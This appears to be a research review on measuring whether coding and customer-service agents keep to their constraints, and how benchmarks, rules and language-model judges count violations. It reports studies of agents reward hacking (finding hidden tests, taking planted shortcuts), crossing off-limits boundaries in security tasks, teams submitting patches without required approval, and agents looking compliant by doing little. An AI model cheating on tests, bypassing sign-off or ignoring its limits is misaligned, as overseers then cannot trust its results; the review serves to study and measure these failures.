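However, if a violation scores zero, an agent that can't find a legitimate improvement loses nothing by breaking a rule, since it would score zero anyway, and it gains if nobody notices. A negative score for violations would remove that incentive.

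### Does selecting on pass rate favour violators?

It's tempting to conclude that choosing or training agents by pass rate will favour those that break constraints. This argument has three premises:

1. Violations produce passes that the agent would not otherwise have achieved.
2. The grading counts those passes.
3. Some agents gain more from violations than others, by enough to outweigh differences in ability. In training, the equivalent is that a model's violating attempts earn more than its compliant ones.

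Suppose H is an agent's pass rate with the shortcuts closed, and S is the number of percentage points that shortcuts add. Its reported pass rate is H + S. A less able agent B will outrank a more able agent A if

S_B − S_A > H_A − H_B

Composer 2.5 ranked below Opus 4.6 (max) on SWE-bench Multilingual under strict conditions but above it under standard ones. Opus scored 4.5 points higher under strict conditions, but Composer gained 7.3 points more than Opus under standard conditions and finished 2.8 points ahead. Opus 4.8 (max) ranked first under both conditions, though shortcuts increased its lead.

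The first premise often fails because an agent that can solve the task has less to gain from cheating. In SWE-Gate, the model with the highest pass rate also had the lowest share of passes that violated a constraint. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9%.

Closing the shortcuts makes the second premise false, but it doesn't necessarily change how the agent behaves. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents kept trying to cheat on very long programming tasks, but none of the attempts the audit identified across 1,300 runs earned a reward. Closing every shortcut can be difficult. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked one way to reach a hidden test, but in a new run the agent found another copy of the test.

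Whether the third premise holds depends on which shortcuts a benchmark leaves open, so an agent that shows little cheating on one benchmark may still cheat on another. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the standard conditions in Jain's tests. But in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, it had the highest cheating rate of seven models, at 76.1%. Results for Opus 4.8 also conflict. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested it on twenty tasks and concluded that recent Claude models had resolved earlier problems with reward hacking, whereas Jain's auditor found that the model had retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs.

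For training, Shen's experiments provide the clearest support, because the model learned to violate constraints when doing so raised its score. But Shen designed the conflict tasks so that violations would raise the score, and it is still unclear how often this happens in real training tasks.

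## Does constraint compliance come at the cost of task success?

Cursor's tests showed that blocking a shortcut lowers an agent's pass rate, but most constraints have nothing to do with shortcuts. An agent can preserve an interface or reproduce a bug first and still write a correct fix, so following such instructions won't necessarily lower its pass rate.

A trade-off between compliance and success can mean that the agents that solve the most tasks tend to comply least, or that any given agent would solve fewer tasks if it complied more. Either can be true without the other. SWE-Gate's results fit the second meaning but not the first. GPT-5.5 had both the highest pass rate and the highest conditional compliance, but every model passed fewer tasks when it received the constraint.

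### Do agents that solve more tasks comply less?

The broadest comparison comes from ANCHOR. Zhu and colleagues took real issues from 23 repositories and gave each task about eight constraints. These fall into ten categories: tool use, workflow, scope of changes, code style, implementation, environment, dependencies, security, testing and reporting. Some constraints are also linked by one of three relations:

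- **AND:** the agent must satisfy both constraints.
- **THEN:** the agent must satisfy both in the stated order.
- **PRIORITY:** the constraints conflict, and the agent must uphold the more important one.

Every constraint and relation is an item on the task's checklist. The benchmark has four compliance measures: the shares of individual constraints, relations, and all checklist items that the agent satisfied, and the share of tasks on which it satisfied every item. None of them depends on whether the code passes the tests.

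Zhu and colleagues ran nine models in both OpenCode and Cline, two open-source agent frameworks, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 only in Cline, for 19 configurations in total. The table shows the ten Cline configurations in order of pass rate.

| Model in Cline | Pass rate | Checklist items satisfied | Tasks with every item satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.6% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 37.7% | 62.9% | 9.2% |
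| GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 63.7% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.8% | 60.5% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5 | 33.2% | 60.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 32.1% | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.0% | 59.1% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.5% | 49.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 22.7% | 48.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 22.3% | 30.8% | 4.1% |

Agents that solve more tasks generally comply with more constraints. Across all 19 configurations, the rank correlation between pass rate and checklist items satisfied is 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is probably because some abilities, such as keeping track of a long list of requirements, help with both.

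The rankings by pass rate and by compliance still differ in places. Qwen-3.5-Plus solved only four more tasks than Kimi-K2.5, so it's safer to call the two models equally successful than to say that Qwen is better. But Qwen satisfied 14 percentage points less of the checklist, a large difference that someone choosing between them by pass rate would miss. Qwen-3.5-Plus also solved about 31 more tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 but satisfied a smaller share of the checklist (45.0% against 49.0%).

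How the models compare also depends on how compliance is measured. GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied the fewest items by a wide margin, yet it completed more full checklists than four other models. These counts are small, though. A rate of 4.1% is about 15 tasks, and Qwen-3.5-Plus's 2.2% is about eight.

A correlation across agents could hide a conflict within individual tasks if an agent tended to solve the tasks on which it broke constraints. Zhu and colleagues checked this for the 18 configurations with a model in both frameworks. In 13 of them, the agent completed the full checklist more often on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed. The average difference was only 1.7 percentage points, so success on a task is a poor predictor of compliance on it. This is weak evidence against a conflict, because agents may find it easier both to pass the tests and to follow the instructions when a task is easy.

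Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured compliance in real projects. Many repositories contain a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, with instructions that coding agents load at the start of a session. The researchers matched 621 versions of these files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 repositories. A language model then wrote a script to check each instruction that leaves a trace in the files, such as a naming style for functions, which excluded instructions like "run the linter". This produced acceptable scripts for 4,123 instructions.

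On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed many instructions every time and many others never. This split is partly due to small samples. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and 540 instructions applied to just one, so the rates for those 540 could only be 0% or 100%. The scripts also check whole files rather than only the changed lines, so an agent can get credit or blame for code that was already there.

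The 59.8% figure is within the range of ANCHOR's results, which suggests that partial compliance isn't limited to benchmarks with long artificial checklists. But Voria and colleagues didn't measure whether the commits achieved what the programmer wanted, so their study can't show whether the more compliant agents were also more successful.

### How an agent can look compliant by doing little

Many of the scripts in that study look for a breach and report compliance if they find none. A commit that changes only a settings file can't break a rule about naming Python functions, so such a script would count it as compliant. Voria and colleagues therefore excluded commits that changed no files of the relevant type. Including them would have inflated every compliance rate with what they call "empty compliance".

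An agent that edits nothing also complies trivially with every prohibition, such as "add no new dependency", but it fails every obligation, such as "add a regression test". Its compliance score therefore depends on how many of each the benchmark includes.

In ANCHOR, compliance was highest for constraints on dependencies (72.4%), security (68.7%) and the scope of changes (66.6%). Zhu and colleagues note that many of these are prohibitions or limits, which an agent can often satisfy by being cautious. Compliance was lowest for constraints on reporting (41.0%) and workflow (50.1%), which require the agent to do something, often at a particular time. The dependency and security categories have only 49 constraints each, so their exact ranks are uncertain.

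*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) shows how this affects a ranking. It tested sixteen models on 555 simulated customer-service and sales tasks, such as transferring money between accounts or handling a return. An agent succeeds only if it meets every requirement. For 165 of the tasks, the requirements include at least one prohibition, such as not attempting a transfer that the customer's balance can't cover. The table compares the overall leader with the three lowest-ranked models.

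| Model | Success on all 555 tasks | Prohibitions kept (165 tasks) | Full success (same 165 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 92.1% | 72.7% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 65.6% | 95.2% | 59.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 84.8% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50.3% |

Nemotron Super had the best record on prohibitions of all sixteen models but ranked 14th overall. It also made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, and had the most failures caused by a missing required action. It complied with the prohibitions on 157 of the 165 tasks but fully succeeded on only 98, so on 59 tasks it avoided the forbidden actions without fully succeeding. Gemini did the same on 32 tasks.

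A low success rate alone doesn't produce this pattern. Nemotron Lightning succeeded about as rarely as Nemotron Super, but it made the most tool calls (7.7 per task) and tied for the worst record on prohibitions. So an agent that rarely succeeds can look very compliant or very non-compliant, depending on how much it does along the way. Nemotron Super's lead over Gemini on prohibitions is only five tasks in a single run, so it may be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that safety and usefulness conflict. They point out that a model may avoid a forbidden action without refusing it, either because it did too little to get that far or because the agent framework never offered it the necessary tool.

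Coding agents also seem to have more trouble with obligations. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios for teams of four or five agents. One agent writes the patch, others review and approve it, and another submits it. Each agent represents a different person, with private notes and rules. The benchmark separately scores whether the patch fixed the issue, whether the team completed the required workflow, and whether it followed constraints on which files it must change, which it must not, and which agent must approve the change.

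No team edited the forbidden file, which contained fake secrets. In all 65 cases where teams running Claude Opus 4.7 or one of the three newer models broke a rule about files, they had left a required file unchanged. Some of these failures were understandable, because the opening message listed every required file but the private notes often named only some of them.

Qwen3-32B, the weakest model tested, kept the constraints in 37.6% of runs but completed the workflow in only 4.4%. Its teams often stayed within the permitted files and got approval, but then skipped other steps. Ranking by constraint compliance alone would give them credit for workflows they rarely finished.

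Prohibitions aren't always the easier constraints to follow, though. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* describes tests of 12 models in conversations of different lengths. For one of them, Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with obligations stayed at 100%. According to the paper, a model that meets an obligation leaves examples in the conversation that it can copy later, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples, and the original rule has to compete with a growing amount of other text.

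These results are compatible with the others if a prohibition is harder to follow when it forbids something the agent would otherwise do. Few agents have any reason to open a secrets file while fixing an unrelated bug. A ban on bullet points is harder to follow because many models use them by default. For a coding agent, a ban on tidying up nearby code may be more like the ban on bullet points.

### Does receiving constraints lower the pass rate?

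To test whether constraints make an agent less successful, researchers can run it on the same tasks with and without them. Zhu and colleagues did this for all 19 configurations. Their main comparison covers 14 of these, made up of seven models that were each run in both frameworks. On average, the pass rate rose by 0.7 percentage points when the agents received the constraints. Individual changes ranged from a 4.1-point fall (DeepSeek-V3.2 in Cline) to a 4.5-point rise (Qwen-3.5-Plus in OpenCode). Across all 19, the average change was about 0.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate, the highest, fell by 1.7 points.

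The individual changes are similar in size to the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs, so they may be mostly noise. The averages are more informative and rule out a large general loss in task success from adding these constraints to the instructions.

They don't show that *obeying* the constraints leaves task success unchanged, because an agent can ignore a constraint and still solve the task. The comparison therefore measures the effect of being given constraints, which may be much smaller than the effect of following them. None of the 19 configurations completed the full checklist on more than 19% of tasks, and most did so on less than 8%. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks without constraints and, when given a checklist, follows all of it on only 10% of tasks. Even if full compliance halved its success on those tasks, its overall pass rate would fall only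 to 38%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

Constraints can also help an agent complete the task, which could hide any cost of complying with them. An instruction to reproduce the bug before fixing it is good advice, and an instruction to change only one folder shows the agent where to look. The model that wrote ANCHOR's constraints had access to the reference patch. Zhu and colleagues told it not to reveal the solution, but they acknowledge that the constraints may still contain some indirect hints.

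A steady pass rate also doesn't show that an agent could have satisfied every constraint and still solved the task. Five engineers reviewed the constraints on 50 of the tasks and judged 94% feasible. If infeasible constraints occurred randomly at that rate, about 40% of tasks with eight constraints would have at least one that no agent could meet without failing the task.

If agents often broke constraints because they had to choose between compliance and a working fix, many violations should look deliberate. A language model sorted the 20,726 checklist failures of the 14 configurations by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the requirement, 21.9% to the agent giving it a low priority, and 5.2% to a lack of ability. This suggests that agents overlook constraints more often than they knowingly sacrifice them. But the labels are guesses based on the text of the constraint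 and the grader's reasoning, and an agent that overlooks a requirement may leave much the same record as one that ignores it on purpose.

Sometimes compliance clearly reduces task success. In three of the five kinds of scenario in SWE-Team-Bench, an additional agent responsible for quality, security or releases had to approve the change. In the tests of the newest models, a limitation of the set-up prevented these agents from reading some of the records they needed. With Claude Opus 5.5, they withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. Twenty of the Opus runs that ran out of turns had already produced a correct patch. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they withheld approval in 52 runs, and in 49 of those the team submitted the patch anyway.

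Whether Opus 5.5's caution reduced its task success depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues tested the code whether or not the team had submitted it, so waiting didn't lower the measured success rate. The delay would still have been a problem for someone who needed the fix that day. But a sign-off rule exists to stop changes that nobody has verified, so it is arguably meant to cause delays when evidence is missing.

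### Requirements that change the whole design

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) found a much larger drop in task success. Agents had to build the server side of a blogging site from an empty folder. The written specification always described the same 19 operations, such as registering a user, publishing an article or deleting a comment, but the number of requirements for the program's internal structure varied.

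Every task named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries for building web servers. Beyond that, a task could include up to three structural requirements:

- **Architecture:** divide the code into four layers, with each layer depending only on the one below.
- **Database:** store the data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- **Data access:** use a particular object-relational mapper, a library that lets the program handle database records as ordinary objects instead of writing database queries by hand.

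The valid combinations gave 80 tasks. Each agent attempted its tasks three times, and the same 291 checks on the running server determined its score. A separate program searched the code for evidence that the agent had met the structural requirements, and a run that broke any of them scored zero.

The table shows the average share of checks passed for the eight configurations that passed more than half of them without structural requirements.

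| Model (agent framework) | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 (OpenHands) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (mini-SWE-agent) | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (mini-SWE-agent) | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (mini-SWE-agent) | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (mini-SWE-agent) | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (OpenHands) | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
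| GPT-5-mini (OpenHands) | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini (mini-SWE-agent) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |

These configurations lost an average of 30 points, with a range of 14 to 46, when the number of structural requirements rose from zero to three. Scores didn't always fall steadily. GPT-5.2 did much better with three requirements than with two. To save money, Dente and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Kimi and MiniMax on only 16 of the tasks, so each of those models' scores is based on 12 runs.

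The agents mostly followed the requirements but wrote programs that didn't work properly. A violation set a run's score to zero, but when Dente and colleagues recalculated the scores without this penalty, the average loss was still 28 points. Among runs that passed the tests under structural requirements, at most 0.7% broke a requirement. For Qwen3-Coder-Next in mini-SWE-agent, 71% of the failed runs had errors in the program's logic, while 1% were classed as constraint violations.

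The structure checker was fairly lenient. For example, it accepted code with three of the four layers, and an agent could load the required library but still write its queries by hand. Stricter checks would probably have found more violations, but that wouldn't explain the loss of working behaviour.

To estimate how much each requirement lowered scores, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed only in that requirement. Naming a database had the largest effect, a reduction of 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite. The layered architecture lowered scores by 9.1 points. Adding an object-relational mapper to a task that already had a database lowered them by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

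The database result makes sense because a database adds work. The agent has to set up tables, write correct queries and handle the database's own errors, when it could otherwise keep the articles and users in the server's memory. Bad queries and database errors caused nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors. Across the study, the average run produced about twice as much output with three structural requirements as with none.

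The experiment used one blogging specification and models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer agents may lose less. Dente and colleagues also tried 20 tasks in which agents had to restore missing features to existing projects with a layered structure and a database. No configuration succeeded on more than 55% of them. These tasks had no version without the structure, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from it.

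### Why the two studies differ

Task success barely fell when ANCHOR's agents received constraints, but it fell by 30 points for the capable agents in *Constraint decay*. The most important difference is how often the agents complied. In ANCHOR, even the best configuration failed 31% of the checklist items, and it could often fail them without affecting the tests. In *Constraint decay*, nearly every run that passed the tests also met the structural requirements, so the scores better reflect how following them affects task success.

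The constraints also differ in how much they change the work. ANCHOR's tasks are mostly small repairs to existing code, with 218 of the 358 reference patches changing 50 lines or fewer. Many of its constraints don't change the repair, such as using one search program instead of another or listing the commands in the final report. Zhu and colleagues also tried to exclude any constraint that would prevent a solution. By contrast, Dente and colleagues imposed requirements that shape almost every file of a new program.

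Differences in scoring may widen the gap further. ANCHOR counts solved tasks, while *Constraint decay* counts individual checks that run in a fixed order. Later checks use the account and article that earlier ones created, so a single fault in the login code can cause a large share of them to fail.

It's debatable whether the full 30-point drop should count as a loss from compliance. A company that needs its data in PostgreSQL has no use for a server that keeps it in memory, however many checks the server passes. For that company, the score without structural requirements measures performance on a different and easier job. The drop still matters to anyone who sees an agent quickly build a working demo and expects it to do as well under their company's rules.

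SWE-Gate falls between the two in design and in how much task success is lost to compliance. Like ANCHOR's, its constraints apply to small repairs, but they change what the code itself must do.

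## How accurately can violations be counted?

SWE-Gate detects violations with tests. ANCHOR applies fixed rules to the patch and trajectory where possible and uses a language model to judge the rest. Each method misses some violations and flags some compliant work, so a reported violation rate depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

### Tests, rules and judges

| Method | What it can check | What it tends to miss | What it may wrongly flag |
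|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | How the final code behaves | The agent's process, and any case the test doesn't run | A valid solution that differs from the expected one |
| Rule | Changed files, imported libraries, commands and their order | Requirements that need interpretation | Harmless side effects |
| Language-model judge | Anything in the patch or trajectory it receives | Details in long trajectories | Borderline cases |

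A test covers only the cases its author thought of. SWE-Gate's Stata test exports complex numbers and requires the error message to contain `complex128`. A patch would therefore pass if it named the type for complex numbers but for no other unsupported type. The test would also reject a patch whose message said "complex numbers", although a maintainer might accept it.

Rules can also check the trajectory, such as whether a command ran before an edit. But a rule that detects changed files doesn't show why they changed. Running a program sometimes alters a text file that the agent never meant to edit, so in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inspected such cases by hand. Scripts make mistakes even on the more objective constraints. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check these constraints in long coding sessions, and human checkers agreed with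 the scripts on 92.1% of a sample.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested rules and judges on correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent after inserting one known fault into each. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types, which its rules didn't cover. An extra rule that required a set order of steps caught one of the missed types. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the checker had passed, so it either found many genuine breaches or was too strict about harmless differences.

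In the same tests, a mid-sized judge model that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and it flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It caught only 18% of the cases where the reply contained an invented promise. A smaller judge caught 99% of all faults but also flagged every correct run, so its high detection rate didn't mean it could tell faulty runs from correct ones.

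Judges can miss violations that a simple rule would catch. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared the two methods on general workflow tasks and reports that a judge given the full conversation and the grading code missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that rules had caught. It also reports that adding the server logs didn't help. A judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. The best judge that Do and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators on 96.5% of cases about whether a coding agent had read the right files, but on only 72.0% of cases about whether it had followed its instructions.

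Combining methods helps when they miss different violations. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into runs of clinical agents. Rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of several judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Adding more judges of the same kind is less useful, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that predictions of a jury's accuracy that assumed its judges erred independently were typically off by eight or nine percentage points.

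### How often does ANCHOR's judge agree with engineers?

Zhu and colleagues compared ANCHOR's judge with five senior engineers on 480 checklist items. The engineers had the same evidence as the judge but not its verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched the engineers' majority verdict on 89.4% of items.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of items pass, a judge that passes everything will be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often each side says "pass":

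κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. ANCHOR's judge scored 0.78, which implies that about 52% agreement would be expected by chance. The engineers' agreement with one another was slightly higher, at 0.83. The judge's kappa was highest on items that a rule could verify (0.86) and lowest on the THEN and PRIORITY relations (0.69), which concern the order of steps and conflicts between constraints.

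Three patterns account for 87% of the disagreements:

- **Partial compliance (41.2%).** The judge tended to pass an item when the agent had met only part of it, such as a report that listed the changed files but left out the test results.
- **Order (26.7%).** The judge sometimes accepted two required steps in the wrong order.
- **Words and actions (19.4%).** The judge was more lenient when the agent's report acknowledged a constraint that the agent hadn't followed.

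The judge was too lenient on testing, workflow and reporting, so ANCHOR probably understates violations, especially in those categories. Reporting already had the lowest compliance of any category. The study also can't show whether the judge's evidence was complete, because the engineers worked from the same excerpts as the judge.

Flawed constraints would make the results misleading even if the judge were perfect. The same engineers judged 94% of the constraints in 50 tasks feasible, 94% consistent with the repository, and 96% realistic, meaning that a senior engineer might plausibly impose them. An infeasible constraint might, for example, limit edits to a folder without the relevant files. The engineers assessed constraints one at a time, so the audit doesn't establish that an agent could satisfy all of a task's constraints together.

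### Violations that the outcome doesn't reveal

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how many violations would be missed by checking only the outcome. In its 30 simulated security assessments, the instructions put certain systems or actions off limits, and the agent could reach its goal only by crossing that boundary. Success therefore proves a violation, but an agent that failed may also have crossed the boundary.

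Eight models each made 180 attempts in the same agent framework. A program checked whether the agent had submitted the right answer, and a language-model judge read the trajectories of the attempts that failed this check.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Agent submitted the answer, which proves a violation | 227 |
| Agent obtained the answer but didn't submit it | 46 |
| Agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the answer, according to the judge | 285 |
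| No violation found | 882 |

The judge found 331 violating trajectories that the outcome check missed. In the 46 where the agent obtained the answer, a text search of the trajectory confirms the violation. Caldwell and colleagues saw agents cross the boundary, recognise they had done so, then look for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns.

Some of the other 285 are probably false alarms. An expert reviewed 100 of the failed attempts, 50 of which the judge had flagged, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged attempts and found none in the other 50. At that rate, about 238 of the 331 would be genuine, and the outcome check would still have missed about half of all violations.

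Adding the judge's findings also reversed the order of two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had fewer proven violations than GPT-5.4-mini (34 against 36), but more when the judge's findings were included (81 against 71). Both gaps could be due to chance. These rates don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every task forced a choice between the goal and the boundary.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

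Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant attempts that it leaves unflagged. Together they determine the rate it reports:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Agent A violates a constraint in 10% of attempts, and agent B in 20%.

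| Agent | True rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

Both reported rates are too high, and half of A's reported violations are false alarms. Correcting the rates shrinks the gap between the agents from 10 percentage points to 8, and B no longer appears to violate constraints twice as often as A.

As long as the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, their order stays correct on average. But if A's trajectories are harder to follow and the judge's specificity for A is only 80%, A's reported violation rate rises to 27%, making A look worse than B.

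In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real reversal of this kind when judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below the other. Both judges were much worse at assessing the better model's answers.

A judge might also favour models from its own developer. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the same pairs of coding trajectories from agents running those two models. The judges disagreed about the winner in 23% of comparisons. In 18%, each preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other family. Much of this difference came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. On instruction compliance, each judge preferred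 its own family's agent in three comparisons and the other family's in two, which is little evidence of favouritism.

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the calculation, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For agent B, this gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 20%. Caldwell and colleagues applied the same correction to the attempts their judge had reviewed, which lowered Claude Opus 4.8's violation rate from 30.0% to 22.6%. The correction lowered the rates of all eight models without changing their order, but it used the same pair of error rates for every model, so it couldn't show whether the judge was stricter with some models than others.

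Sharing error rates in this way can widen the false gaps, as in Fiedler's biology example, where they grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Estimating error rates separately for each model avoids this problem but requires human labels for each one. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers.

ANCHOR's kappa can't be used in this formula because it combines missed violations and false alarms in one number. Zhu and colleagues also don't report the judge's error rates for each agent. They did find that ranking the agents by the engineers' labels on the 480 items gave nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This makes a large reversal unlikely, though closely ranked agents could still be in the wrong order.

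### What should count as a violation?

Even with the same perfectly accurate records, two researchers could rank agents differently if one counts satisfied constraints and the other counts fully compliant tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks with ten constraints per task. The first breaks one constraint in every task, and the second breaks five constraints in each of four tasks and none in the other six. The first agent satisfies more constraints (90% against 80%), but the second has more fully compliant tasks (six against zero).

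A similar reversal occurred in Wen and colleagues' coding sessions, in which the user gave new instructions over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 78.6% of constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 71.0%, but Gemini satisfied every constraint in 11.1% of turns, compared with 8.7% for Claude. Gemini had more perfect turns early in a session, but its performance declined faster.

Requiring agents to satisfy every constraint also magnifies detection errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied constraints, and its errors are independent, an agent that satisfies all ten constraints on a task has only a 60% chance of being counted as fully compliant.

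Counting individual actions shows how often an agent broke a rule within a task. ScopeBench doesn't do this, so it counts an attempt with one forbidden request the same as an attempt with fifty. But the share of actions that break a rule depends on how many actions the agent takes. One forbidden command is 5% of a 20-command trajectory and 0.5% of a 200-command one, so an agent could improve its score by running more harmless commands. Counting violations per task avoids this problem but still treats a skipped report and a deleted database as equal.

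The ranking of agents can also depend on which attempts are counted. In OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ANCHOR's full checklist on 44 of the 358 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 41. Among the tasks that each agent solved, GPT-5.4 was ahead, completing the checklist on 18 of 130, compared with 16 of 134 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences are far too small to show which agent is more compliant.

Someone deciding whether to merge a passing patch needs the violation rate among passing attempts. Failed attempts matter more when the agent can do damage along the way, since deleting a customer's data is just as harmful if the agent then fails to fix the bug. But including failures can make a weak agent look better. Trinity Large Thinking had the lowest violation rate in ScopeBench, but it reached the goal in only 12.2% of attempts even when nothing was off limits.

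## What does a first-attempt score show that a final score does not?

A programmer who is unhappy with an agent's patch can rerun the agent from scratch, or tell it what went wrong and let it continue. Both tend to raise the pass rate, so an agent's final score is usually higher than its first-attempt score. The gap matters because extra attempts cost money and someone has to check them. Neither score shows whether the agent kept to its constraints, and retrying until the tests pass can hide large differences in compliance.

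### Two meanings of "first attempt"

A first attempt can mean the first of several independent runs, in which the agent starts from the original repository with no memory of the other runs. It can also mean the first submission within a single run, after which the agent gets feedback and keeps editing its code.

*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) measures first submissions within a run on 26 C++ programming tasks. The first-round score counts tasks that pass the first round of tests, and the two-round score adds those the agent fixes after feedback. A third measure, conditional recovery, is the share of first-round failures that the agent fixes in the second round.

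Suppose two agents both finish with 20 of the 26 tasks solved. One solves 18 on the first attempt and recovers 2 of its 8 failures (25%), while the other solves 10 on the first attempt and recovers 10 of its 16 failures (63%). Their final scores are the same, but the second agent needs feedback on twice as many tasks, which means twice as much supervision if a person has to find and describe the faults.

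The final score also depends on how good the feedback is. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one model to repair code and another to write tests for it. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair agent scored 68.3% before feedback and 72.6% after feedback from the generated tests. With feedback from the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests, which an agent wouldn't normally see, it reached 77.6%.

Some agents make better use of feedback than others. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague requests for websites, then had a simulated user describe what didn't work. Among seven models run in OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth after the first round (37.2%) but third after three rounds (80.7%). The models ranked third to sixth in the first round scored within four points of each other, so Gemini's starting rank may have been bad luck. But it gained 43.5 points from the first round to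 the third, while GLM-5, which it overtook, gained 34.8.

Another round can also lower the score. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), a team of agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro built a messaging application. In the third round, the team fixed profile editing but broke user search, message sending and several other features, and its score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

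In both senses, a "first attempt" is the first result the agent hands over, which may follow a lot of trial and error. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 iterations in a single attempt, in which the agent could run its own tests and rewrite its code.

### pass@k and pass^k

For independent runs, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

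*PythonSaga* (2024) traces pass@k to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. The usual way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's original Codex model.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure how reliably simulated customer-service agents succeed in all k attempts at a task. They argued that pass@k suits code generation because tests can pick out a working solution from many attempts. Consistency matters more for a customer-service agent because it must succeed with each customer. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of their retail tasks in a single attempt, but on just under 25% in all eight attempts.

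To estimate either measure, researchers run the agent n times on a task and count the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

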